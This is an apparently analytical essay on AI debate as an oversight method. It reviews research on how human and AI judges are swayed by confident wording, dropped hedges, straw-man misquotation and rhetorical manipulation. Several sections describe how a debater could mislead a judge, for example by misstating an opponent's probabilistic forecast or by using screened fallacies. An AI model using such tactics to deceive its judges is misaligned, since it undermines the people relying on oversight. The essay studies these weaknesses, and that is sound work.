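A gave a low number for the chance that the plant would open, and it stayed closed. If people react as they did to the stock forecasts, A will get less credit than if A had written "unlikely", because some of them won't be sure whether A expected the plant to open. B can mislead those people by saying that A predicted it would. A could have written "unlikely, about 30%" in March, but would probably have lost more credibility if the plant had then opened.

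A could also have stated the same forecast as a 70% chance that the plant would still be shut at the end of June. Bagchi and Ince (2015, quoted in the American Marketing Association release *Predicting the weather or the economy?*) studied why a 70% forecast seems more accurate than a 30% one. They found that people focus on the event the forecaster names, such as one team winning, and neglect the alternative. They suggest that pundits might build a reputation by drawing attention to their higher forecasts. Naming the more likely outcome would have a simpler benefit for A, because the claim would still have come true even if B dropped the "70%".

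In all these experiments, people read a few sentences about a stranger, including the forecaster's own wording, and nobody argued to them about whether the prediction had failed. A debate judge hears B's accusation, which might strengthen the habit of grading by right and wrong, and may also hear A's reply, which might weaken it. A lower rating also might not change a decision. Jenkins and colleagues found that the volcanologist's choice of words or numbers had no significant effect on whether people would evacuate a city after the next warning, or, in a later experiment with floods and forest fires, on what they would pay for home insurance. All the participants were human, so a language model acting as judge might behave differently.

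### Judging forecasters by striking outcomes

People also tend to grade forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that economists who had warned of the 2007–08 financial crisis became known for superior foresight. After a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, prosecutors tried a group of scientists for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six of them of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. If people check forecasts only after disasters, someone who always predicts disaster will look wise. Skilled forecasters then face the dilemma in the paper's title, because honest forecasts will make them look bad in the cases people remember.

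Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and random noise, and the noise accounts for two thirds of the variation. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and predicts it. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only that the overall average is 0 and predicts 0 every time. The "extremist" knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it, which is a deliberately bad forecast.

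| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist does by far the worst over all outcomes but the best over the highest 5%. Very high outcomes usually happen when both the signal and the noise are high, and nobody can forecast the noise. When the outcome is 2, for example, the perfect forecaster will on average have predicted about 0.67 and the extremist about 3.17, so the perfect forecaster is off by 1.33 and the extremist by 1.17. The problem fades as noise decreases, and when there is little noise, the perfect forecaster does best even among the extreme outcomes.

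A debater can create the same dilemma without wishing to be unfair. Suppose B proposes to test A on the car industry's three biggest surprises of the year, which sounds neutral. Even if B quoted every forecast exactly, the test would penalise good forecasters, who will have given most big surprises a low probability, and favour a rival analyst who predicts upheaval every year.

Lerch and colleagues explain that a judge can safely group cases by what the forecaster said, but not by what happened. A judge could therefore check A's calibration on all the events to which A gave about a 30% chance, including those nobody remembers. That requires a record of A's forecasts with their original probabilities, but a judge who sees only the debate may have just the forecast about the plant.

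## What confident and hedged wording does to human and AI judges

A judge who has seen none of A's other forecasts must decide how much to trust A from the debate alone, and A's wording is one of the few clues. So the judge might trust A less just because A wrote "30%", before B misstates anything.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found some support for this worry. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who said how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident; the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. An earlier press release on the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers assessed 24 stocks and were right about the same number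 of them, but that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

Price and Stone proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, the advisers' confidence even influenced how many correct calls students thought each had made. The less confident adviser would have had the better Brier score. Suppose both advisers are right about 70% of the stocks, but one always states a probability of 70% and the other 95%. Their average scores are 0.21 and 0.27, and lower is better. Students who count only right and wrong calls will rate the two as equally accurate, and may then prefer the more confident one.

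The heuristic often works in ordinary conversation, because people who know more tend to sound surer. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, a study of people working in pairs, those with strong evidence were first to suggest an answer almost three times as often as those with weak evidence. Confidence had a similar effect whether the pairs talked face to face or by computer, which suggests people convey it mainly through words. It could therefore affect written AI debates too. But experimenters usually assign debaters their sides at random, so a debater can sound sure of an answer it was told to defend.

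### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confidence can make a witness less credible when the witness makes an error. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. Students believed the sure witness more. But in half of the transcripts, the witness mistakenly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half before the time the victim gave. Students who read these versions found the sure witness less credible than the unsure one.

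In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an unconfident witness who disagreed about a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible, even though the mistake was not about the accident.

After further experiments with witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only when they lack other information. Once they have evidence about a speaker's calibration, they trust speakers whose confidence was justified.

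This gives B a reason to exaggerate A's confidence. If B changes "30%" to "will" and also says that the prediction failed, A looks like the confident witness who made a mistake, the witness people trusted least. Without the failed prediction, the change might help A, since people are drawn to confident speakers.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) measured how much credibility confident advisers lose when they are wrong. The 184 participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, spreading probabilities over 14 ten-pound ranges. They then read an adviser's answer and could revise their own. They earned lottery tickets under a scoring rule closely related to the Brier score. Each adviser was either 95% or 30% confident on average, and gave either five right answers or five wrong ones while participants learned the true weights.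 Participants rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones when the advisers were right (4.00 vs. 3.67), but less credible when they were wrong (2.23 vs. 2.84).

It makes sense to trust the confident adviser less after five misses. If the answers are independent and the adviser is calibrated, an adviser who is 30% confident in each answer has a 17% chance of missing five in a row (0.7⁵). At 95% confidence, the chance is about one in three million.

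In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could find out if the adviser had been right. The table shows how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's answer, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
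| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs one lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people followed confident advisers more than hesitant ones, whether or not the advice was accurate. When feedback was free, they followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the difference between confident and hesitant advisers was not statistically significant. When feedback cost a ticket, people were less likely to check a confident adviser, with 35% buying feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant adviser.

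Rereading the transcript also takes effort for a debate judge. B's confident claim about what A predicted benefits B if the judge doesn't check it, but if the judge checks and finds it wrong, B may lose more credibility than a debater who had written "A seems to have expected a June opening".

Price and Stone's students also had information about accuracy, yet they preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suspect that calibration was harder to assess in that experiment. Students had to combine probabilities and outcomes for many stocks, whereas one mistake by a witness is easy to notice. B's accusation is just as easy to follow because it involves only one date and one closed plant. A's best defence might be a long record of forecasts, but judges may find that hard to use.

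### Unsure advisers and uncertain forecasts

"I'm not sure" and "a 30% chance" both express uncertainty, but people respond to them differently. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguished between them in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In several of the studies, people received advice about that day's basketball or baseball games. The advice was always good because it came from betting-market data, but its wording varied. Some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, some began with "I am not sure, but", and some gave the Cubs a 57% chance. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

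People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure. They did not generally give lower ratings to uncertain advice, and sometimes preferred it. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, shows how much the exact words mattered:

- People rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" above the flat prediction.
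- They rated "I am X% confident that" about the same as the flat prediction.
- They rated "will probably win" below it.

More than 80% of participants chose an adviser who gave an approximate chance over one who gave a flat prediction, regardless of the order in which the two appeared. Similarly, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that in all but one of a set of studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose an adviser's numerical estimate over their own when the estimate came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found that news readers noticed when an article gave a numerical range, but that this had only a minor effect on their trust.

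*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of this research, offers a possible reason. A number makes it seem that the speaker has measured or calculated something, whereas vague words may make the speaker seem ignorant. For the same reason, a precise number can make a speaker less credible when the outcome seems impossible to calculate. A judge might therefore ask how A arrived at 30% for a single plant. Impersonal wording probably helps too, since *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that people find a statement about the world more credible than one about the speaker's state of mind.

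These findings are compatible with the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone compared two advisers who both gave probabilities, and students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with categorical predictions. In their seventh study, people's preference for uncertain advice was greater when the stated probability was higher. So people may prefer "90%" to both "will" and "60%". A's probability is low, which might count against A, so A had another reason to name the more likely outcome instead.

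Choosing thoughtful judges may not remove the preference for confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed very certain. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, tended to like the overconfident adviser more. The results may differ because people who enjoy thinking hard don't necessarily stop to question a first impression.

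A human judge will probably not penalize A much for saying "30%". Saying "I'm not sure, but I doubt the plant will open" would be riskier, and "probably" also seems worse than a number.

### AI judges and hedged answers

The AI judges in one early test penalised hedges much more than these people did. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures whether adding words of confidence or doubt to an answer changes a judge's verdict. The researchers took the 20 expressions of confidence and the 20 of doubt that language models used most often, and had GPT-4o insert them into existing answers. Human reviewers then checked that the results read naturally. An answer might begin "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but", while the facts stayed the same.

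EMBER has two parts. In the first, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and says whether the candidate is correct. In the second, the judge sees an instruction and two responses, without a reference answer, and picks the correct one. The table's results for the first part cover only correct answers that GPT-4 wrote, while those for the second part cover all pairs.

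| Judge | Accepts correct answer: plain | Accepts correct answer: hedged | Picks correct response: both plain | Picks correct response: only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

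Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, even though it could compare them with the reference answer. GPT-4-turbo was an exception in the first part, where it accepted answers slightly more often when they were hedged. In the second part, all five judges picked the correct response less often when only that response was hedged.

Most judges preferred plain statements to ones with added words of confidence, and they liked hedged statements least. B's "A predicted that the plant would open by June" is a plain statement, the style these judges liked best.

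In a further test, Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, that share fell to 22.8%. A debater trained with this judge might quickly learn to stop expressing uncertainty.

Part of the penalty may be reasonable. When a judge doesn't know the answer, "I'm not sure" is some evidence that the speaker doesn't know either. This justification is weaker in the first part of EMBER, where the judge had the reference answer. Even there, some hedges were strong enough that a strict judge could treat the response as declining to answer, such as one that began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but".

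Nine people who judged a sample of 100 items from the first part did not show the same bias. They were right 87.3% of the time with plain or emphatic answers and 87.0% with hedged ones. This small comparison doesn't contradict the confidence heuristic. Like the participants with free feedback in Sah and colleagues' experiment, these people could see the correct answer and had little need to rely on tone.

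EMBER also doesn't show how a judge would treat A's "30%", because it left out numerical probabilities. Its hedges are closer to the "I am not sure, but" that people disliked in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. An AI judge might be more tolerant of a number, as people are.

### Do newer judges still penalise doubt?

The five judges in EMBER date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Larger models were generally less affected, so the penalty for hedging may have shrunk. But GPT-4o, among the most capable of the five, still accepted correct answers 19 percentage points less often when they were hedged.

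Two studies of newer models are relevant, although neither repeats EMBER's test. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether models comparing answers to 650 questions had consistent preferences, for instance when the two answers swapped places. Even the best performers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where the answers were of similar quality. With a judge this inconsistent, a hedge could plausibly decide a close debate, but the study did not vary the hedging.

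Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied how models use hedges in their own writing. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many of the new responses contradicted the sentence. If three of ten did, they put the model's confidence at 70%. They then calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, such as "I think".

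Liu and Cohan did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions and found that the phrases did not keep a stable meaning. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12. Models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the unhedged sentences were removed, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

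Even an unbiased judge may therefore be unable to tell what probability an AI debater meant by "likely".

### Models that yield to confident opponents

In other experiments, models try to persuade each other without a judge. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, although it is closer to a group discussion. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answer 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One model answered first and stated its confidence, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, each could defend or change its answer, for up to four rounds in all.

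Both models were more likely to change their answer when the opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert caution that they can't tell why. The models may have responded to the confidence score itself, or confident critiques may have contained better arguments. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the confidence attached to a critique.

If the models did respond to the score, it was a poor guide to correctness, because they were generally about as confident in their first answers when wrong as when right. Vamosi and Forkert may have contributed to this by telling the first speaker to be more self-confident. Discussion still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Overall, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84% to 89% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78% to 87%.

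Yielding to confidence can be useful if the confidence is honest. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, start from a mathematical model of discussion in which each participant weighs the others' answers equally. On average, this kind of discussion doesn't make participants more likely to be right. If they give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often correct, the group should move towards the truth.

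For example, suppose two of five models have the right answer and three have the same wrong one. With equal weights, the right answer gets 40% of the total. If the two correct models state a confidence of 8 out of 10 and the others state 4, the right answer's share rises to 16/28, or 57%. But if the three wrong models state 10, its share falls to 16/46, or 35%.

Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and to take others' confidence into account. They rewarded the models for correct answers and, through a logarithmic scoring rule, for honest confidence. On a broad knowledge test, one of the models scored 76.9% after such discussions, compared with 72.7% after ordinary ones and 76.4% for a simple majority vote. The gain over voting was small, and it came from models rewarded for honesty. A debater rewarded for winning lacks that incentive, so a judge who learned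 to trust confidence in cooperative discussions could be easy to mislead.

### Hedges lost in summaries

A claim can also lose its hedge without an opponent removing it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models overgeneralise scientific findings when they summarise them. A summary might say that a drug works when the paper reports only that it helped the patients in one trial. This drops a limit on who benefited rather than a probability, but both kinds of omission make a careful claim simpler and stronger.

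This could matter when an AI judge condenses a long transcript before reaching a verdict. If its notes shorten A's forecast to "A expected the plant to open by June", the judge has itself restated the forecast as a categorical claim. A will then look wrong according to the notes, even if B describes the forecast accurately and only mentions that the plant is still shut. If B does misstate the forecast, the notes will seem to confirm the misstatement.

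The risk grows if the judge rewrites its notes after every round and works only from the latest version. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a hedge, A's "30%" has a 73% chance of surviving three rounds (0.9³). A can restore the number by quoting it again, but the judge may shorten this reply too, perhaps to "A disputes B's account". The judge may then decide by which debater sounds surer. It would do better to check the March wording first.

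## Whether misrepresenting an opponent persuades an audience

Several experiments on straw men have found that readers tend to think less of a speaker who misreports an opponent when they can compare the misreport with the original words. The experiments offer much less evidence that the speaker also becomes less persuasive. They used human readers and ordinary claims without probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence of how a judge would respond to being told that A's prediction failed.

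Bizer, Kozak and Holterman ran two of the earliest experiments in 2009. As Younis describes them, participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which candidate they preferred. One candidate's statement either did or did not contain a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant state. Over the whole sample, the straw man made no difference. It did increase support for the candidate among participants who thought the election was in a distant state, but had no effect on those who thought it was in their own.

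Bizer and colleagues also compared people by their "need for structure", the wish to settle on an opinion quickly. Younis reports that the straw man was more persuasive to people with a high need for structure, while another summary of the same experiment reports the reverse. Younis's version fits better with the researchers' explanation that straw men work on people who aren't reading carefully.

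A judge whose job is to get the answer right is probably more like the voters who thought the election was their own. But the judge can still lose focus near the end of a long transcript, or when the disputed point seems minor, as a forecast about one battery plant easily could in an argument about a year's car sales.

### Which distortions readers accept

The wording of a straw man also matters. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald tested this in three experiments, reported in *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (2019). In each experiment, 30 people read 40 short dialogues, half of them containing a straw man, and said how far they agreed with what they had read.

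In one experiment, people more readily accepted distortions of what a speaker had said outright than distortions of what the speaker had only implied. For example, if someone says that having a child means "a lot of financial charges", an opponent can stay close to the wording and exaggerate it to "financial ruin", or can claim the speaker implied that "it is only about the money". The researchers had predicted the opposite in a talk, because a distortion of an explicit claim is easy to compare with the original. They later suggested that familiar wording leads people to read less carefully.

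They also wrongly predicted that readers would miss a distorted standpoint more often than a distorted argument. Readers found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted an argument than when it distorted a standpoint.

Both results favour B. "A predicted that the plant would open by June" repeats nearly all of A's words, and B uses it to attack a supporting forecast, not A's view about car sales. However, the samples were small, and the first result has another explanation: "financial ruin" may have seemed more acceptable because it is closer in meaning to the original, not because of its wording. Changing "30%" to "will" alters few words but changes the meaning a great deal, so the two explanations predict different reactions from readers.

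Schumann and colleagues also found that a straw man was less acceptable when the speaker introduced it with *puisque*, a French word for "since" that presents what follows as the other person's view. A follow-up with 162 French speakers tested *puisque* and three similar connectives. *Puisque* lowered agreement with the speaker from 3.92 to 3.68 on a six-point scale, while *comme* ("as") had no effect. These averages cover both faithful and distorted replies, so *puisque* seems to have made readers warier of attributed claims in general. Schumann and Zufferey (2020), in *Connectives & Straw Men. Experimental approach on French and English*, call this a forewarning effect and report that it differs between the two languages. B's "predicted", a verb rather than a connective, may be too ordinary to make a judge wary.

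In all four parts of the follow-up, people agreed less with a speaker who distorted the other's argument. Average agreement was between 3.30 and 3.97 after distorted replies and between 4.30 and 4.78 after faithful ones. Readers may not have noticed the distortion, however. In the researchers' main example, Barbara wants more support for young parents because children are expensive, and Alexandre answers that family allowances should rise. His reason is that parents are under economic pressure in the faithful version and that "it is only about the money" in the distorted one. Readers could prefer the faithful version without checking what Barbara had said, because its reason supports her and the other sounds like a sneer.

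Schumann (2022) found in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* that people, whether asked about agreement or disagreement, easily notice that a speaker who uses a straw man disagrees with the person being misrepresented. Noticing this wouldn't help the judge of an AI debate, who already knows that the two sides disagree.

In the follow-up, straw men may also have hurt their targets. In the *puisque* part, average agreement with Barbara was 4.62 after a faithful reply and 4.40 after a distorted one, although her words were the same. The *comme* part showed a similar drop, from 4.89 to 4.74, and the difference was not significant in the other two parts. The researchers attributed these answers to participants' own opinions, but those should have largely cancelled out, because different people saw the same dialogue with different replies. Or the faithful reply may have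 raised agreement with Barbara by supporting her, rather than the distorted one lowering it. Either way, Alexandre lost about a full point by distorting her argument, far more than Barbara lost.

### Losing trust without losing the argument

To separate these effects, an experiment must vary only the misreport. Younis did this in three preregistered experiments, recording his predictions and methods in advance. In each, 200 participants read six exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation. The first speaker gave two arguments for one charity. The second speaker restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or didn't restate them, and then gave an argument for the other charity. That argument was identical in all three versions, and the accurate and distorted restatements had the same number of words.

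Beforehand, 81 other people rated how accurately the second speaker had represented the first, on a scale from 1 to 7. The distorted restatements averaged 2.54 and the accurate ones 4.88, so the distortions were fairly obvious, at least to people who had been asked to look for them. Even the accurate restatements averaged less than a point above the middle of the scale.

The first experiment measured trust with six pairs of words, such as dishonest and honest. In the second, participants rated how reasonable the reply was. In the third, they rated how persuasive it was and said which charity they would choose. The table gives the estimated averages, all on seven-point scales.

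| Judgment of the second speaker | No restatement | Accurate restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.37 |
| Reasonableness | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.08 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.15 |
| Choice of charity (7 = definitely the second speaker's) | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.69 |

Misrepresenting an opponent lowered speakers' trustworthiness ratings by 0.35 to 0.39 points and their reasonableness ratings by 0.67 to 0.74. It did not significantly affect persuasiveness or the choice of charity, although Younis had predicted that it would make speakers less persuasive. Restating the opponent's case accurately brought no significant benefit over not mentioning it.

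Younis's explanation is that people judge a speaker's conduct separately from the speaker's reasons. Someone may think the second speaker was unfair to the first and still believe that the second charity does more good per dollar. The argument for the second charity was the same in every version, so people had no reason to change their minds about it. This seems sensible, because a rude or careless advocate can still be right.

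The results don't rule out a modest effect on persuasion. Compared with no restatement, misrepresentation moved the choice of charity 0.12 points towards the second speaker's, with a standard error of 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 points away from that speaker's charity to 0.39 points towards it. The results also don't rule out that the speaker gains about as much in charity choice as they lose in trust. Because different people took part in each experiment, we don't know whether anyone who lost trust in the speaker still chose that speaker's charity.

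A debate judge may have more reason than these readers to let trust affect the verdict. The readers could assess the second speaker's argument for themselves, while a judge who hasn't seen the source material must often rely on a debater's account of it. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and would treat B's evidence as favouring B's answer by 4 to 1, but by only 2 to 1 after catching B in a misstatement. If A's evidence favours the other answer by 3 to 1, the odds for B's answer fall from 4:3 to 2:3, or from 57% to 40%, and B loses. If A's evidence favours the other answer by only 1.5 to 1, the probability of B's answer falls from 73% to 57%, and B still wins.

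If B loses the judge's trust by misquoting A, this changes the winner only when the debate is fairly close. A judge who states a probability would reflect the lost trust whether or not the debate is close. If B is defending the right answer, a judge who votes for A to punish the misquotation gets the question wrong. A judge who sets conduct aside will avoid that mistake but may give B the win with no penalty for misquoting A.

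### "Some" becomes "everyone"

The straw men in *Fallacies and biases* (Seremeta, Flecken and Andone, 2024) came closer to deleting a probability than these distortions did. They changed the scope of a claim, for example from "some" to "everyone" or from "sometimes" to "always". In one exchange, one speaker says the country should do more to help refugees, and the other replies that it can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks.

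The 20 participants were all left-leaning and interested in politics. They read 30 exchanges between left-wing and right-wing speakers, and the second speaker used a straw man in 20 of them. The researchers expected people to overlook straw men from their own side and notice those from the other.

Participants rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore their own views.

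| Second speaker's reply | No straw man | Straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 7.09 | 6.01 |
| Right-wing | 3.12 | 2.50 |

Overall, replies with a straw man scored 0.85 points lower than those without one, and right-wing replies scored 3.66 points lower than left-wing ones. The speaker's political side therefore affected scores about four times as much as the use of a straw man. Weaker arguments may account for part of the 0.85-point difference, because the replies with and without straw men made different arguments on different subjects.

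The researchers then interviewed participants about their ratings. Participants were now seeing each exchange for the third time, with both arguments in front of them and no time limit, but they still mentioned the distortion in fewer than half of the cases. Politics made no significant difference, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few participants. The odds of noticing a straw man from one side could have been anywhere from a fifth to nearly twice the odds for the other side.

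Some participants may have noticed a distortion without mentioning it. Seremeta and colleagues think this unlikely for right-wing straw men, since participants were keen to justify their low ratings. They suggest that people can sense an argument is unsound without being able to say why. If so, a judge might trust B less after the misstatement but not mention it in the written reasons for the verdict. Counting only the judges who mentioned it would then underestimate how many reacted to it.

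In an earlier, timed task, participants saw each argument for about seven seconds and then answered a yes-or-no question about what one of the speakers had said. Their odds of answering correctly were roughly twice as high when the question kept the original scope as when it distorted it. The researchers did not conclude that straw men had altered participants' memories. Confirming an accurate description may simply be easier than rejecting a nearly accurate one. That difficulty would still be a problem for a judge who relies on memory, because "A said the plant would open by June" is nearly accurate in its wording.

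The strong effect of political side matters most in debates about controversial subjects, where judges arrive with opinions. A judge who arrives without an opinion may still come to favour one debater during the debate. Schumann cites the philosophers Scott Aikin, John Casey and Robert Talisse for the view that a straw man works particularly well on an audience that already thinks its target is weak. B's misstatement might therefore do more damage late in a debate that A is already losing.

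### From short dialogues to debates

People in these experiments could usually see the original statement, which was only a sentence or two long. A judge may have to look for A's "30%" several speeches back, or may never have seen the March analysis. The misstatement is also harder to notice than the ones Younis used. People would probably rate its accuracy between that of his distorted and accurate restatements, because A did make a forecast about June and only the probability is missing.

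A straw man may help a speaker when judges miss it, even if straw men have no effect on average. To use invented numbers, suppose a third of judges notice the misstatement and become 20 percentage points less likely to favour B, while the rest miss it and become 10 points more likely to. The average change is then zero. If only a tenth notice, B gains 7 points on average. This possibility fits Bizer and colleagues' finding that a straw man helped only with less involved readers. Younis couldn't check for it in his data because he didn't ask participants in the main experiments whether they had noticed anything, in case the question changed their answers.

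B's case also depends more on the misstatement. In Younis's experiments, the second speaker misdescribed the first speaker's arguments but did not refute them, and the reasons for the other charity did not depend on the misdescription. B's attack on A's analysis depends entirely on the claim that A's prediction failed. A judge who catches the misstatement has no reason to accept the attack and may also trust B less. If the judge misses it, B keeps that trust and A loses credibility over a reasonable forecast. B could therefore gain or lose more than the second speaker in the charity exchanges.

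Finally, participants in these experiments never heard the misrepresented speaker reply. In a debate, A can quote the original forecast, which should make the misstatement much easier to notice. But Younis points out that a straw man can put its target on the defensive, making them spend time justifying earlier words instead of supporting their main claim. Since turns in AI debates are often short, B may benefit from the misstatement even if the judge accepts A's correction.

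## What debate and consultancy experiments show about misled judges

The people in those experiments rated speakers in exchanges a few sentences long. Liu and colleagues gave people a task closer to judging a debate. Each of 369 judges read one debate between two AI debaters about a detective story, without seeing the story itself, and decided which debater was accusing the real culprit. The other debater accused the innocent suspect with the most "guilty" votes minus "innocent" votes in a poll of the original story's readers. Judges received $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict.

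Each debater gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal. The researchers generated one plain debate for each of four stories. They then had a language model rewrite one debater's accusation and rebuttal to use anchoring (returning repeatedly to an early fact), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewritten speeches defended the true side in half of these debates and the other side in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of manipulation from the advantage of being right. Two versions of each rewrite, plus the four plain debates, made 68 debates in total.

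Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the verdicts behind this estimate were mixed.

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side manipulated | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% |

The estimate is half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with the plain debates, however, manipulation added 21 points to the second speaker's share and nothing to the first speaker's. The researchers' statistical model assumes that manipulation helps both speakers equally, so it estimates the first speaker's share in plain debates at 61%, when the observed share was 71%. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the difference between the speakers may be due to chance. If it is real, manipulation helped only the second speaker,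 who had the last word.

### The debates with fallacies

Analysed alone, the fallacy debates moved verdicts 7.1 points towards the manipulated side. The interval runs from 3.9 points in the opposite direction to 18.0 points towards that side, so the effect could be large or absent. The estimates for the other three manipulations ranged from 7.2 to 11.1 points and none was significant alone, so there is no sign that fallacies work better or worse than the other manipulations.

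There is no separate estimate for the straw man fallacy. Only 76 people judged a debate containing a fallacy, so if the seven fallacies were spread evenly, about eleven people saw a straw man, far too few to estimate its effect.

The straw men also differed in type from B's. In an example from the researchers' instructions, a defence lawyer argues that one timestamp is uncertain, and the opponent replies that the defence wants the court to believe "no digital record can ever be trusted". This stretches the scope of a claim, much as changing "some" to "everyone" does. In the instructions for writing each speech, the researchers also told the model not to change the certainty of the planned content. If the model obeyed, it could not have turned a "30%" into a "will", even if a detective story had included such a figure.

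The design makes it hard to say how large the effect would be in a live debate, partly because the researchers rewrote one debater's speeches and left the other's as they were in the plain debate. The opponent was therefore still replying to the original arguments. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway people "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but the opponents in their study had no opportunity to respond to the fallacy itself. In the plant debate, A could quote the March forecast, and the effect might shrink.

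The researchers also kept only manipulations that had already worked. Six AI models judged every debate, and a rewritten debate passed if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise the researchers generated it again. A debater's first attempt at a fallacy would presumably be less effective than those that passed this screening. But a debater in training would also get many attempts and keep what worked.

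Because of the screening, the AI verdicts can't show how well fallacies work on AI judges in general, but they do allow a comparison between models. Each model had eight fallacy debates in which it could switch to the manipulated debater, having sided against that debater in the plain version. GPT-5.4 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash each switched in six of the eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in one. These counts don't reliably rank the models, because each model gave only one verdict per debate and a nearly undecided model would switch easily. They do suggest that a newer, larger model isn't automatically harder to mislead.

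### Who noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased debating. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed biased debating, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% could name the manipulated side, and only 11% the type of manipulation. Judges of the fallacy debates did worst at naming the side, with 18 of 76 correct. Just six picked the correct type, perhaps partly because the questionnaire described fallacies only as the repeated use of "one selected reasoning shortcut". Someone who had spotted a straw man might not have recognised it from that description.

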